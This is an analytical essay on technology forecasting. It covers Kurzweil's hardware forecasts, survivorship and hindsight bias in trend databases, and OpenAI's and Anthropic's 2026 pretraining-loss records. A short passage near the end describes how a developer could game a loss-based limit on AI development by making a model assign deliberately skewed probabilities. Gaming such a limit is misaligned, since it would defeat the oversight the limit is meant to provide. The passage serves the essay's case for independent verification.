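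Lanier also argued that exponential processes are local and bounded. His example was dinosaurs, which competed to be larger until they died out and other competitions replaced that one. Kurzweil accepts that each technology has a limit and expects another to succeed it, as has happened four times in computing. But four past successions don't prove that a fifth will come in time, and the next particle accelerator technology hasn't arrived.

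### Three-dimensional circuits and clock speeds

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) identified the sixth technology as "three-dimensional molecular computing", with carbon nanotubes as the most promising approach. He expected it to replace flat chips as they reached their limits, by about 2020. In 2007 he called this a mainstream view and said that a nanotube-based circuit would reach the market in 2008.

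Nanotubes have not replaced silicon. In 2019 a team at MIT built a nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, when silicon processors had billions. Manufacturers did start building in three dimensions, but with stacked silicon dies and layered flash memory. The forecast of three-dimensional molecular computing therefore seems right only about the third dimension.

The clock-speed forecast failed more clearly. *The Singularity Is Near* used the chip industry's roadmap for its projections, and in 2002 that roadmap forecast clock speeds of almost 29 gigahertz by 2016. The fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 4 gigahertz in 2016, and today's fastest still peak at around 6.

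This failure also undermines the transistor-cycle measure. A halving time of 1.1 years means that a dollar buys 88% more transistor cycles each year. If faster clocks contributed about 40% a year, as they did from 1986 to 2003, cheaper transistors contributed about 34% (1.88/1.40 = 1.34). Without faster clocks, the halving time would lengthen to about 2.4 years, even if transistors kept getting cheaper at the same rate. Kurzweil quoted the 1.1-year figure in 2007, three years after Intel gave up on faster clocks.

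### What $1,000 buys now

In his most famous hardware forecast, Kurzweil predicted that computers would outpace the brain in computational power by 2020. The interviewer reports this prediction in the introduction to *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (Kurzweil, 2003). Kurzweil meant a machine costing about $1,000. His estimates of the brain's power ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the highest.

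Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card released in January 2025, is convenient for a test because its list price is $999. The table uses Nvidia's peak ratings and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Shops have often charged more than the list price.

| Arithmetic | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Share of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.9 trillion | 0.009% |
| 32-bit | 56 trillion | 0.6% |
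| 4-bit | 900 trillion | 9% |
| 4-bit with sparsity | 1,800 trillion | 18% |

Going from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit numbers with sparsity multiplies the card's result by 32, which equals five years of progress at Kurzweil's rate. The forecast failed at its upper estimate of 10¹⁶, which the card falls short of in every format. Against the low estimate of 10¹⁴, the card reaches about half the target at 32-bit precision and nine times the target at 4-bit. Nobody knows which precision is right for a brain, so the forecast was too loose to test below its upper estimate.

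Growth over time is easier to judge because the precision can stay fixed. The RTX 3080 of September 2020 cost $699 and was rated at 30 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, or 43 trillion per $1,000. The RTX 5080, released four years and four months later, offers 32% more per dollar. Doubling every year would have given a 20-fold gain. Four-bit speed per dollar also rose by 32%, since the older card could already multiply 4-bit whole numbers. But a chart that rated the 2020 card at 32 bits and the 2025 card at 4 bits with sparsity would show a 42-fold gain, or a doubling about every ten months.

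In 2009 Kurzweil also predicted that computation per dollar would rise a billionfold in the next 25 years, as it had since he was a student. That is about 30 doublings, or one every ten months. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a leading graphics card in 2009, cost $379 and was rated at 2.7 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. The RTX 5080 offers about eight times as many per dollar, or twelve times after inflation. The forecast required a gain of roughly 300,000-fold by the RTX 5080's release. With the newer card's 4-bit rating, the gain is still only about 250-fold.

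Forecasts for large machines were more accurate. Kurzweil said in 2007 that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and Japan's K computer passed that speed on the TOP500's benchmark in November 2011.

Moravec's forecast for cheap machines has also held up well. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) compared the human retina with computer vision programs and estimated that the retina does the work of 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

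Grace (2015) treats 2.3 million MIPS as roughly equal to a trillion floating-point calculations per second. By that conversion, the RTX 5080's 32-bit rating is about 130 million MIPS. Moravec's forecast therefore came true by roughly his own standard, if a graphics card's peak rating counts as general computing power. By 2009 he had lost some confidence in the forecast. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* notes that he then expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years, seemingly because costs had been falling more slowly since 1990.

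### Charts extended to graphics and AI chips

Jurvetson updated Kurzweil's chart through 2016, and again after Tesla presented its own AI chip in 2021. The newest points are graphics processors, followed by chips specialized for neural networks. These fit the chart's rule of plotting the best price-performance at the time, but the products that qualify are increasingly limited to certain kinds of work.

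Switching from one type of chip to another can raise the line by itself. In 2009 Intel's Core i7-920, a general-purpose processor, cost $284 and could do about 85 billion 32-bit calculations a second. AMD's graphics card could do 24 times as many calculations a second per dollar. A chart that followed processors up to that year and graphics cards afterwards would jump by about four and a half doublings at the switch. The gain is real only for work that can be split into many identical pieces, which includes most AI.

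In a 2024 talk, Kurzweil himself extended the curve further, to Nvidia's B200 chip. He put computing at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and half a trillion in 2024, a gain of about 75 quadrillion-fold. The B200 figure matches the chip's advertised speed of 20 petaflops at a price of $40,000. That speed is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, and the chip is about 500 times slower in 64-bit arithmetic.

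Using the 4-bit figure or the 64-bit figure makes little difference to the average doubling time over 85 years, which is 1.5 years with the first and 1.8 with the second. But the two figures differ by nine doublings, nearly all of which would appear in the last decade or so of the chart, the part that a forecaster would extend.

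## Choosing the measure afterwards and leaving out the failures

Lanier's complaint that Kurzweil chose points to fit a curve is hard to settle from a single chart. A better test is to collect many technology trends and apply the same forecasting rule to all of them. The best-known collection is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others built at the Santa Fe Institute. Forecasts tested on it do fairly well, but most of the technologies in it lasted.

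### How technologies entered the database

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used data on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They took whatever they could find in research articles, government reports and market research, as long as the product kept the same functional unit throughout and had at least ten years of production and price (or cost) data with no gaps.

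They tested six formulas for how costs fall. The two most important are a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

Moore: C = B e^(−mt)

Wright: C = B x^(−w)

Here C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants. For each technology, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a procedure called hindcasting. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula, which combines the two laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

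The two laws nearly tied because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g, Moore's law turns into Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found that solar panel costs fell at a yearly rate of 0.121 while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the value of w they measured directly.

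Forecasters can choose later whether to plot costs against time, as in Moore's law, or against cumulative production, as in Wright's. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, point out that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. In 2050, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's. A forecaster who waited until 2050 to choose a law could say that the trend held if the cost matched either forecast.

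### Errors on held-back years

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year's surprise permanently shifts the level. If the surprises have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the error in a forecast τ years ahead has variance

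K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from error in the estimated slope. Farmer and Lafond used only six years of data for each forecast (m = 5) and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years across 53 technologies. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but were larger because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this raises the variance of a ten-year forecast by about 70%. The table applies the adjusted formula to three of their technologies.

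| Technology | Cost reduction expected in ten years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Low-density polyethylene | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.5 |
| Solar panels | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.9 |
| DRAM memory | 90-fold | factor of 15 |

Polyethylene and solar panels have the same average trend, but a ten-year forecast is much more useful for polyethylene. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast.

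Their published forecast for solar panels can now be compared with actual prices. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and at the estimated rate of decline they would have cost about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical cost of $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The outcome was about a quarter below the forecast, well within the expected error of a factor of two.

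### What could not enter

Hindcasting guards against judging a formula by the same data used to fit it, but it can only test the series that exist. Suppose 100 new technologies each improve by 10% a year for five years, then half of them stall and their makers abandon them. A database that requires ten years of data will contain only the half that kept improving. Every hindcast from year five will show the trend continuing, even though it continued for only half of the technologies.

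The CCD memory behind Moore's data point for 1975 failed commercially soon afterwards, and products like it tend to go missing from trend data. Other products go missing because nobody kept publishing their prices and production figures, even though they stayed on sale. Trends that end early also rarely get a name. Clock rates rose by almost 40% a year for 17 years, a much longer run than the one behind Moore's 1965 paper, but there is no named law for that trend.

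Nobody has a list of failed technologies comparable to the surviving records of closed investment funds, which give an idea of how much leaving out failures can matter. *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023) cites research on US stock funds from 1993 to 2006 in which leaving out the closed funds raised the average return by 1.57 percentage points. According to the paper, the funds beat the market benchmark on average only when the closed ones were left out.

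Farmer and Lafond also removed some failures themselves. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. Only about seven of the 66 would have passed their test by chance, so most of the 53 improvements are real. But the test used each technology's whole history, including years that a forecaster partway through could not have seen. A product whose cost fell for years and then rose back would fail the test, so the results would exclude the bad forecasts made for it.

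"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" reports that its results hold up when half of its 53 technologies are deleted at random. This shows that the results don't depend on a small group of technologies, but it can't show what the missing technologies would have done, because every random half comes from the same survivors.

The collection is also narrow. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 series as chemicals, a category that includes metals. Many of these series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973, which made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive. That end date makes the trend look better, though nobody chose it for that reason. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database comes from published experience curves, not from a representative sample of products.

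### Ten candidate measures

A second kind of selection happens within a single technology, because most technologies have several reasonable measures. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes research that tracked 28 technologies with 71 metrics, and the *Engineering System Evolution Database* (2020) has 31 categories of metric for seven systems, including cars, refrigerators and passenger aircraft.

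Suppose progress in a technology has slowed, and each of ten measures independently has a 20% chance of staying on its old trend. The chance that all ten fall behind is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is an 89% chance that at least one stays on trend. A commentator who looks for such a measure afterwards will probably find one.

Real measures are rarely independent. Smaller transistors once made chips denser, faster and cheaper at the same time, so ten measures of a chip partly measured the same thing. The more closely the measures move together, the fewer separate chances there are of finding a trend by luck.

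| Relationship between the ten measures | Chance that at least one stays on trend |
|---|---|
| Independent | 89% |
| Each has a 35% chance in good times and 5% in bad, equally likely | 69% |
| Five pairs that always move together | 67% |
| All ten always move together | 20% |

In each row, any one measure still has a 20% chance of staying on trend. But measures can also be negatively correlated. When engineers can't improve one specification, they often work on another, as chipmakers did when they added cores instead of raising clock speeds. If exactly two of the ten measures always stay on trend, though not always the same two, a search for a measure that stayed on trend will succeed every time.

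The search also weakens the evidence. Suppose each measure has an 80% chance of staying on trend if progress is continuing and a 20% chance if it has slowed. If a single measure named in advance stays on trend, that favours continued progress by 4 to 1. If an on-trend measure is picked afterwards from ten independent ones, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1, because the search would nearly always find one either way. If the commentator reported that two measures had stayed on trend and eight had not, the evidence would favour a slowdown by about 4,000 to 1.

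### Start dates, record-holders and breakpoints

Even when the technology and the measure are fixed, the choice of data points can change the slope of the trend. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 specifications, it tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. About 78% of the bursts of substantial improvement in these levels lasted a single year.

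When progress comes in steps, the measured growth rate depends on where the chart starts and ends. Suppose a specification jumps fourfold every ten years and doesn't change in between. Its long-run average is a doubling every five years. But a chart that runs from just before one jump to just after the next shows 16-fold growth in about ten years, which looks like a doubling every two and a half years. A chart that starts just after a jump and ends just before the next shows no growth.

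M'Hamdi and Jeong found that, in the typical case, only 1.5% of products came within 25% of the frontier, which they define as the best level reached so far. This frontier can't fall, even if later products are worse. It is the right measure of what engineers can make, but a poor guide to what most customers buy.

Choosing breakpoints gives an analyst still more freedom, because they can treat a slowdown as noise, a temporary dip or the start of a new trend. A statistical test can estimate the number of breaks so that the analyst doesn't have to judge it by eye. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (2026) applies such a test to yearly gains in the highest life expectancy of any country. It finds almost no support for a change in the average gain of about 0.18 years per year, and this result holds for several time windows, although the size of the fluctuations did change.

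### Airliners after the jet age began

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600. That is a doubling every 14 years. At that rate, airliners would have reached 12,000 miles an hour by 2018. Most airliners today instead fly slightly slower than the 707, because drag and fuel use rise steeply near the speed of sound.

The choice of data points also affects the trend in airliner speed. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles an hour from 1976 to 2003. On a chart of the fastest airliner to date, speed more than doubles in 1976 and never falls, but on a chart of the fastest airliner in service, it drops sharply in 2003. The dataset *scientific data of some functional measures of technology* (2018) covers airliner speeds for 1932–1965 and 2014–2017, so it leaves out all of Concorde's years in service.

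Someone who wanted to show continued growth could switch to passenger-miles, the total distance that all passengers fly. These rose from about 68 billion in 1960 to 5.1 trillion in 2018, doubling roughly every nine years, which is faster than speed ever grew. But passenger-miles depend on incomes and fares as well as on aircraft. Airlines could double the figure by buying twice as many of the same planes.

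Fuel efficiency is a better substitute. Fuel burned per passenger-mile fell about eightfold over the same period, a halving every 19 years or so. Airlines pay for fuel, so this gain has made flying cheaper. Some of it came from filling more seats rather than from better aircraft. The start date also makes the improvement look larger, because the first jets burned roughly twice as much fuel per seat as the last large piston airliners. A chart of new aircraft that begins with the 707 therefore includes gains that only brought jets back to the efficiency of piston airliners.

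Cheaper flights matter more to most passengers than supersonic ones, so a chart of fuel use or fares may describe their gains better than a chart of speed. But a traveller can't use trends in fuel use or fares to predict when the flight from London to Sydney will get shorter.

### Measuring the function instead of the component

The best defence of changing measures is that people want a function, such as travel or light, and don't care which component provides it. A measure of the function should outlast any one technology. Record life expectancy, for example, kept rising at a steady average rate while the main source of improvement moved from saving infants and children to keeping older people alive. An analyst who tracked only child mortality would have missed the later gains.

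But measuring the function can also reveal a slowdown that measuring a component would miss. Baumgärtner and Farmer divide the cost of building wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Suppose each part costs $700 per kilowatt today. After 25 more years at those rates, the turbine would cost 64% less, but the total would fall by only 32%. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. For solar, the panels and the other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so the cost of panels was a good guide to the total cost.

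Even the cost of a megawatt-hour doesn't fully measure what customers want, because it excludes the cost of storing electricity for use at night and on calm days.

Tests on held-back data partly answer the objection that measures are chosen in hindsight. Nagy and colleagues, and Farmer and Lafond, applied the same kind of measure, unit cost, to nearly every technology, so they could not pick speed for one and efficiency for another. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues also found that experience curves, a kind of simple trend, predicted energy costs better than experts did.

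Hindsight does not always favour growth. Wagenvoort (2026), in an Oxford thesis, finds that standard methods of fitting S-curves tend to underestimate the ceiling, so an analyst who says a technology is levelling off can also be wrong for statistical reasons.

### Targets named in advance

Some remedies need only better record-keeping. Farmer and Lafond listed the 13 technologies they rejected along with their growth rates, so readers can add them back to the sample. M'Hamdi and Jeong reported screening 907 candidate specifications, of which 185 had changed too little to qualify, before arriving at the 204 in their forecasting tests. Readers can therefore see how the sample was selected, although they still can't tell from the 204 how common stagnation is.

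Databases also need updating after the original paper comes out. When Our World in Data (2023) republished Farmer and Lafond's series, the data still ended in 2013. Adding the following decade would test all the old trends, including those that have stopped.

Forecasters can report several models as well as several measures, since publishing only one projection hides the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that equally defensible models can give very different cost projections from the same learning rate. For instance, one model may assume that every country learns from worldwide production, and another that some of the learning stays local.

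The strongest remedy is to name the measure and its target before the data arrive. The chip industry did this for decades, with a mixed record. From the early 1990s, committees of engineers published roadmaps that set targets for dozens of quantities up to 15 years ahead.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 130 nm generation in 2004 (set in 1994) | Intel's first products came out about three years early |
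| Memory chips with a half-pitch of 22 nm in 2016 (set in the early 2000s) | Samsung was mass-producing 18 nm memory in 2016 |
| Clock speeds of almost 29 GHz in 2016 (set in the early 2000s) | The fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 4 GHz |

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip. Someone choosing a measure in 2016 could have used half-pitch to show that the industry was on schedule, or clock speed to show a sevenfold shortfall. Because the committees had published targets for both, anyone could see that chips had kept shrinking but had not sped up as much as expected.

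The roadmaps' correct forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because firms planned around them and may have helped make them come true, as Mollick argued of Moore's law. The missed forecast of clock speed is more informative, because chipmakers wanted faster clocks and still could not deliver them. The committees regularly revised their tables, so only the old editions show how large the misses were. The international roadmap ended in 2016, and the engineering association IEEE started a successor with a wider scope.

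## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

Before reasoning models arrived, AI developers judged a new language model largely by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. They kept recording the loss after late 2024, when attention shifted to reinforcement learning, but published little of it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how the loss had changed after that shift until OpenAI released its record in November 2026. Anthropic released its own record in December.

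### How developers calculate the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really did come next, and average the negative logarithms over all N tokens of a test text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

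*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is a loss of 1.54. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 1.30. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is not perfectly predictable.

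The perplexity, e^L, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM introduced the term in 1977 to describe how hard a speech recognition task is, according to DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026). OpenAI calls the loss L "log-perplexity".

Developers calculate pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning (RL) begins, so the loss doesn't measure the effects of RL. RL can make a model much better at solving problems and writing code without improving its predictions of other people's text. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, reasoning in text before answering doesn't reduce perplexity either.

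### OpenAI's record

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Within days, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by then many people had concluded that pretraining had reached its limits.

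*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders their first good look at pretraining loss data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The post argues that AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of text. The two are equivalent because an ideal compressor uses −log₂ p bits to encode a token to which the predictor assigns probability p. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would therefore shrink the compressed test code by 23%.

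The table gives the values from the post that overfeed.news lists, with two conversions. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
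| Middle of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.69 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look small because they are averages per token, but they compound over a long text. A fall of 0.15 in loss multiplies the probability a model gives to a 100-token passage by e¹⁵, or about three million.

Nearly all of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. The AI commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has a loss only slightly lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Between the two, only GPT-4.5, a larger model, improved much on GPT-4. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

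### Two straight lines

Cotra and Denain of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit.

The fit matches 2026 better than it matches earlier years. OpenAI released the first GPT-3.5 models in March 2022 and ChatGPT that November, so the first line falls by 0.07 to 0.09 in total, depending on which date is used for GPT-3.5. But the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The first line slopes gently because it averages one large early drop and a long stretch with almost no progress.

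| Stretch | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (2022 to March 2023) | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (March 2023 to December 2025) | close to zero |
| From February 2026, by METR's fit | 0.156 |

If we split the record into three periods instead of two, it looks like two steep falls in loss with a long pause between them. The early rate is based on only two models, so it can't establish that loss fell as fast in 2022 as in 2026, but it does show that the recent steep fall isn't the first.

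The "seven times" figure is also fragile because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If the early slope were 0.04 a year, the ratio would be about four, and if it were 0.015, the ratio would be about ten. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The later slope of 0.156 a year is more useful, though it covers less than a year of releases.

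The trend here also depends on which models are included. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them 14 months apart. A chart of the lowest loss so far would drop in February 2025, stay roughly level through April 2026, and then fall steeply. METR's line instead runs through all the models, including those that were worse than GPT-4.5.

Neither version accounts for how much computation each model took to train. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish gains due to larger training runs from gains due to better methods.

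### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less marked than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

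These values can't be used to rank the two companies, because each used its own test text and some text is easier to predict. Code repeats names and follows strict rules, so a model will usually have a lower loss on code than on a novel. Progress on one kind of text also may not carry over to another. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on many kinds of text instead of assuming that progress carries over.

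The companies could link their records, as statistical offices link price indexes, by running both sets of models on the same text. Keeping that text out of everyone's training data would be difficult. OpenAI avoids this problem for its own models by measuring loss on its private code, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and the loss depends on how finely it cuts. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and the negative logarithms add up to 910, which gives a loss of 0.91. A later model predicts the same code better, with a total of 870, but its tokenizer cuts it into only 950 tokens. Its loss is 870/950, or 0.92, so the better model seems slightly worse. Dividing both totals by the number of characters instead would remove the problem.

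OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the published chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to produce fewer tokens for the same text. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide some progress in 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one that produces more tokens.

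### The test text and the share of code

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem for a trend than for a single score. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses, and the effect mostly cancels out when we compare them. The greater risk is that this code isn't representative of anything else.

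Ord's more specific objection is that developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. If they double the share of code in the training data, loss on code should fall even if the model learns nothing more about the rest of the world. Part of the fall in 2026 would then reflect a change in OpenAI's training data.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers evidence against this from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly. Ivanov used loss and release date to predict capability scores, and it made little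 difference which collection the loss came from.

This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it. The models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and much larger models tend to predict everything better, so losses on code and on web text would correlate strongly even if some developers had trained more heavily on code. On individual data sets, the correlations were sometimes weaker. None of this tests OpenAI's own training data. OpenAI could answer the objection directly by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

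OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked this measure because the loss fell. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for training AI models, OpenAI already relied on loss on its internal code when it developed GPT-4.5, well before 2026. Public benchmarks had become unreliable because training data often included their questions or close variants. However, OpenAI chose when to publish, and its figures refer to the "current" main test set, so the text in the test set may have changed since GPT-4.5.

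### Two years of research at once

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "null hypothesis" under which the measurements are right but the fall is less surprising. On this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements, then fixed the problem and applied the improvements together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit.

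OpenAI had also acquired far more computing power by then, so it could follow the first success with larger runs. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart, and outsiders think a company's largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but criticizes METR for leaving the possibility out of its report.

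A backlog fits well with what researchers know about loss. They usually describe it with a scaling law of the form

L = E + A / C^a

Here C is the computation used in training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and a are constants. If C grows by a fixed percentage each year, the second term shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so the loss falls by less each year. The curve can steepen only with an unusual jump in computation or better methods, and gw's account includes both.

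The loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in the autumn of 2026. If the improvements had arrived evenly, it would have fallen by about 0.043 a year, which is twice the slope of METR's first line but just over a quarter of the slope of the second.

At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months. At 0.043 a year, it would take about 20 months. If the fall in 2026 came mostly from a backlog, the rate should drop back once OpenAI has used up that backlog, although AI systems that speed up research could prevent that.

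Anthropic's curve gives gw's explanation some support. A company whose pretraining had not stalled should have had steadier progress before 2026 and a weaker bend afterwards, and METR found both. But Anthropic's loss also appears to have started falling somewhat faster, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain.

### Loss as a limit on AI development

OpenAI published its record partly to propose a new use for it. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

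Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has a serious drawback as the basis for a limit, because a company that stopped at the agreed loss could keep making its models more capable. Techkoll reports from the same article that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Among open-weight models, Ivanov found that capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the frontier.

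A company could also game the limit. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, because it gives the correct token zero probability, yet it may be as capable as any other model. A less obvious way would be to make the model give one correct token in every hundred a probability 22,000 (e¹⁰) times too low. This would raise its loss by 0.1, enough to cancel two-thirds of OpenAI's progress since GPT-4.

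Developers have so far wanted the loss to be low, and they had little reason to deceive themselves with an internal measure. If an agreement set a limit, they would gain from a high loss. Figures published after such an agreement would therefore need more checking than the current ones, ideally by outsiders with access to the base models.

### Whether pretraining hit a wall

People who said in late 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall were partly right about OpenAI. Its loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the tokenizer question affects only how flat that stretch was. They were wrong if they meant that the method had reached its limit. OpenAI showed with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that a larger model could still lower the loss, Anthropic's loss kept falling through the same years, and OpenAI's loss fell further in 2026 than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raschka, who had argued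 all along that pretraining was not plateauing, was right about the method, although OpenAI's loss did plateau for nearly three years.

Outsiders mistook one company's flat stretch for the top of an S-curve. They had little other evidence, because the companies had stopped publishing pretraining loss, which would have helped outsiders tell whether the method had stalled or only that company had.

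Loss was a poor guide to overall progress in both periods. During the flat years, OpenAI's models improved a great deal through reinforcement learning. Their score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 129 for GPT-4o to 147 for o3. When the loss began to fall sharply in 2026, according to Techkoll, neither that index nor METR's showed a matching break in trend.

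## What counts as scaling after reasoning models

In AI, scaling means using more computation or data to get a more capable system. Until 2024, people nearly always meant pretraining, and forecasters plotted a model's loss against the compute used to train it. The loss of OpenAI's models then barely fell for almost three years, yet AI companies said that scaling was continuing. They had begun to also count the compute developers spend on reinforcement learning (RL compute) and the compute a trained model uses to answer a question (inference compute). The vertical axis of the plots also changed, from loss to accuracy on hard tasks.

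### Scaling laws for pretraining

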